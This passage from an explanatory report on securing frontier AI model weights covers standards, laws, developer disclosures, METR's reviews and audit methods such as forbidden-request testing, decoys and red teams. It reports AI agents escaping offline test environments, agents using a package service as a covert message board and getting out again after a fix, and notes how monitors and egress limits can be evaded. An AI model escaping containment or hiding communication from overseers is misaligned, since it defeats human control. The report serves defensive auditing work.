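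| Outgoing data | A cap enforced by hardware | A cap of 20 GB a day |
| Vetting | Repeated every 13 to 18 months, most often for custodians | Once, before someone gets a frontier role |

Mira's three days with the checkpoints would break the second rule. She would have to write her comparison of the two checkpoints in advance, have it tested and signed, and start again if the first result raised a new question. Thiergart and colleagues allow quick experiments on the wider isolated network, but not where the weights are kept.

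The draft also leaves important values blank. For example, it requires tests of whether data can get out, but lets each organization decide how often to run them and how low to set the cap. Two developers could both comply yet have very different levels of protection, so an auditor needs to know the values each one chose. The contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the draft more practical but also means that companies are helping to write requirements they may later be assessed against. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI models to a later version.

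Both standards are overlays or adaptations of an existing control catalogue, SP 800-53. NIST is developing its own series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, which it proposed in August 2025 and has been working on in stages through drafts for public comment. One planned overlay is for AI developers. NIST's May 2026 overlay for high-performance computing already fits the machines in a training cluster, though it has little to do with weights specifically. None of these binds a private company unless a contract or a law refers to it.

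### What the law requires

Some laws oblige a developer to have controls, and others oblige it to describe whatever controls it has.

| Law | Duty to have controls | Duty to describe them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Yes, at an "adequate" level | Mainly to the regulator | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August |
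| California's SB 53 | Only those in the developer's own framework | Yes, to the public | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only those in the developer's own framework | Yes, to the public | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes what "adequate" might mean. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. The measures it lists for unreleased weights include a register of every device and location that stores them, multi-factor login, an audit of authorized users at least every six months, limits on the number of people with direct access, and background checks. Signatories can substitute other measures that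 achieve the same objectives. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but the Act's requirement still applies to both.

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The developer must follow its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that honestly described weak controls and kept to them would comply. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

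Making a description enforceable also gives a company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic has written a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin, cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. The scaling policy recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, but thezvi considers nothing in its third version to be a commitment. A board member reading a description of weight security should ask which document it is in and what happens if the company stops doing what it describes.

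### What six developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about how they control access. The other entries below come from four companies' safety frameworks: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. These versions are all more than a year old, so an auditor should ask what has replaced them.

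| Developer | What it says about access to weights | Date | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Temporary access, with a second person's approval | May 2025 | Its risk report, but not access to weights |
| OpenAI | Approval by several people; fewer standing privileges | June 2024, August 2026 | Part of the July 2026 incident; some routes into internal systems |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends protection from about SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | September 2025 | Nothing known on access to weights |
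| Meta | Limits access to high-risk models to a core research team | February 2025 | Nothing known on access to weights |
| Microsoft | Limits access to the weights of high-risk models to core research, safety and security teams | February 2025 | Nothing known on access to weights |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state attacker | August 2025 | Nothing known on access to weights |

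These statements are hard to compare because they describe different things. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a procedure, Meta and Microsoft name the groups allowed in, Google DeepMind recommends a level, and xAI asserts a result. No company gives the number of people who can read the weights, which would be the easiest figure to compare and would reveal little to a thief.

METR's early-2026 report on four of these developers, including Google and Meta, assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, so it is not evidence about which employees can copy a checkpoint.

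The closest thing to an outside rating is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which controls were missing without seeing the assessments. A few unlocked server rooms would be a very different problem from hundreds of people being able to copy the weights.

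The companies didn't dispute the rating in the replies reported in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic had already conceded in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the required level, as Free Press Journal also reports. This admission is more credible than a claim of strong security would be, because the company gains little by making it up.

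### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The concession appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a 186-page document mostly about whether the company's models might act against it. The section on "Model weight security" takes up less than a page in the appendix on how Anthropic monitors and blocks its models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed a case in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources with nobody monitoring them.

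METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

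The "risk is low" verdict would have been much the same if the controls were poor, and it could change with the next model. A board member could easily misread it as praise for the controls.

Jurkovic and colleagues also found that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of examples left out of the public report than it did from the public evidence alone. Readers of the public report would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, even if every sentence in the report was accurate. The same problem is likely whenever companies describe access to weights, because they have good reasons to withhold details of their security.

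METR had much more information in November for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews covered different subjects, so greater access may not explain why the second raised a new concern. Neither review tested whether an employee could access the weights.

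Even with employee-level access, a small team can examine only part of a company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. An access audit is narrower than a general risk review, so six people could do a good one if they did nothing else.

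Independent evaluation is harder to arrange. Leaders of several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits the labs to external auditors, but the companies largely control what auditors see, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, so a regulator would want to know whether Accenture could lose other business by reporting a failure.

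### Warnings to OpenAI

The evidence about OpenAI comes from internal messages and interviews reported in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times article from September. Besides the two employees whose warnings about monitoring went unheeded before the July incident, other staff had asked about vulnerabilities in software that the company used for day-to-day safety. They said executives brushed the questions aside or acted too slowly.

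Outside researchers described similar problems. When Hacktron reported the break-in described earlier, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's private chat logs on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report stalled in the official reward programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

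OpenAI says it takes every report seriously and acted immediately on the flaws that independent researchers raised. Wardle's account conflicts with this, and the article's employee sources are anonymous. An auditor could settle the matter fairly quickly by asking for records of when the company received, assigned and fixed each report over the past year. The same records would show whether the company handles warnings from ordinary employees faster or slower than those from people who know an executive.

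Frenkel and colleagues also report that a retrospective review at OpenAI found cases of unauthorized internet access that had gone undetected. A record with no incidents may mean only that nobody noticed them, so an auditor has to test the controls as well as read their documentation.

### Trying what the rules forbid

The simplest test is to attempt something that should fail. The invented lab's table has seven roles, five groups of assets and four operations, which makes 140 combinations. The table permits 34, so the system should refuse the other 106. Every night, a script can log in with a test account for each role and try all 106 on harmless marker files stored beside the real assets.

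The script should also try the 34 permitted operations, to confirm that the test account works. If the account's password has expired, the system will refuse all 106 forbidden requests even if the access controls are faulty. The auditor should also check that the log recorded each refusal, since a thief's first attempts may be refused too.

A test that covers only the direct route to the weights would miss infrastructure staff who can read them from a machine's memory. The auditor needs to identify the indirect routes in the graph of effective access and try some of them. For example, the auditor could test whether a member of the evaluation team can start a job under the frontier service account, or whether a backup operator can restore a checkpoint to an ordinary machine.

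Boundaries between segments also need testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident to the three the company reported in July. All four occurred in a partner's test environments that should have been offline. A program that tried to contact an outside server before each test, and cancelled the test if the connection succeeded, would probably have exposed the mistake with little effort.

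Anthropic's search for such cases also shows how a search can miss things. It first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found another set from runs that had also had internet access, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad or worse.

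Checking that a search finds known incidents again is useful, but four is a small sample. A search that catches each incident with probability *q* catches all four with probability *q*⁴. One that misses half of all incidents would therefore still pass about one time in 16, and one that misses a fifth would pass about 41 percent of the time. An auditor can get a better estimate by planting artificial cases, perhaps 50 of them.

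Planting also works for indirect routes, as does having two teams search separately. Suppose one team at the invented lab finds 30 routes to the checkpoint, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all routes, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. The teams have found 36 different routes, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to use the same tools and overlook the same routes.

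### Decoys and red teams

A decoy is a file that nobody has any reason to open. The lab might create a directory that looks like a frontier checkpoint, fill it with random numbers and a unique marker, and alert the security team to any attempt to read it. If a copy turns up outside the company, the marker identifies it.

Decoys work best against an intruder who doesn't know the system. If five of 100 checkpoint directories are decoys and a thief opens 20 at random, the chance of hitting at least one is about 68 percent. A member of the pretraining team can go straight to the real checkpoint, so decoys would have done little to catch someone like Ding, who took documents related to his own job. Backup software and virus scanners read every file, including decoys, so the lab has to exempt their accounts from the alarm. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts can then read the decoys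 without setting it off.

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. In 2024, RAND urged developers to hire outside red teams. When testing access control, the team should start with an insider's rights, because much of the purpose is to learn what one dishonest or compromised employee could do. The lab could give the team the laptop and account of the data engineer from the first section, and then those of someone who can start jobs under a service account.

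The target can be a fake checkpoint made of random numbers, the same size as the real one (2 TB) and kept in the same store. The attacking team then tries to read it and send it out of the building. Few people at the lab should know about the exercise, since a security team that expects an attack will watch more closely than usual. The useful results are how long the attacking team took to reach the file, how long until somebody noticed, and how long until somebody stopped the attempt.

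Detection times can be compared directly with the egress limit. At 20 GB a day, an uncompressed copy takes 100 days to leave, but one compressed to a sixteenth of its size takes only about six. A security team that notices the theft on day nine can therefore stop the uncompressed copy but not the compressed one. An hour-long test transfer at full speed is enough to see whether the limit holds.

After a repair, the team should attack again and look for a different way in. In July 2026, agents got out again within about a day after OpenAI restored its package service.

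### What 300 refusals prove

Auditors often test a random sample and report a failure rate. Suppose an auditor draws 300 forbidden requests at random from all those the lab's system should refuse, and it refuses every one. If the true share of requests that wrongly succeed is *p*, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a control passes *n* tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 300 tests without a failure put the rate below about 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in about 95 percent or more of audits that size.

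Testing a random sample of forbidden requests is a reasonable way to measure random accidents, such as an employee clicking on the wrong folder, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose five of 10,000 possible forbidden requests succeed because of a forgotten service account, a failure rate of 0.05 percent. An auditor who tests 300 requests has an 86 percent chance of missing all five, but an insider who once used that account needs only one attempt. Finding no failures in 300 tests would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with nearly 100 open routes out of 10,000.

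A script can make 30,000 attempts as easily as 300, which lowers the limit to 0.01 percent. If the list has 10,000 requests, the script can try them all. But the list contains only requests that somebody thought of. The agents that used OpenAI's package service as a message board did something that such a list would probably have missed.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all 300 requests go through one gateway that applies one rule, they are little more than a single test of that rule. The result applies only to the configuration tested, which engineers may change several times a day.

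A failed attack by a capable red team is better evidence, because the team chooses its route as an attacker would. Its value depends on how hard the team tried. Two people working for two weeks put in 20 working days. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand attackers such as ten experienced professionals working for several months, which is about 600 working days if they work for three months. The two-week exercise would then have used about 3 percent of that effort. A board told that the red team didn't get in should therefore ask how many people tried, for how long, and with what initial access.
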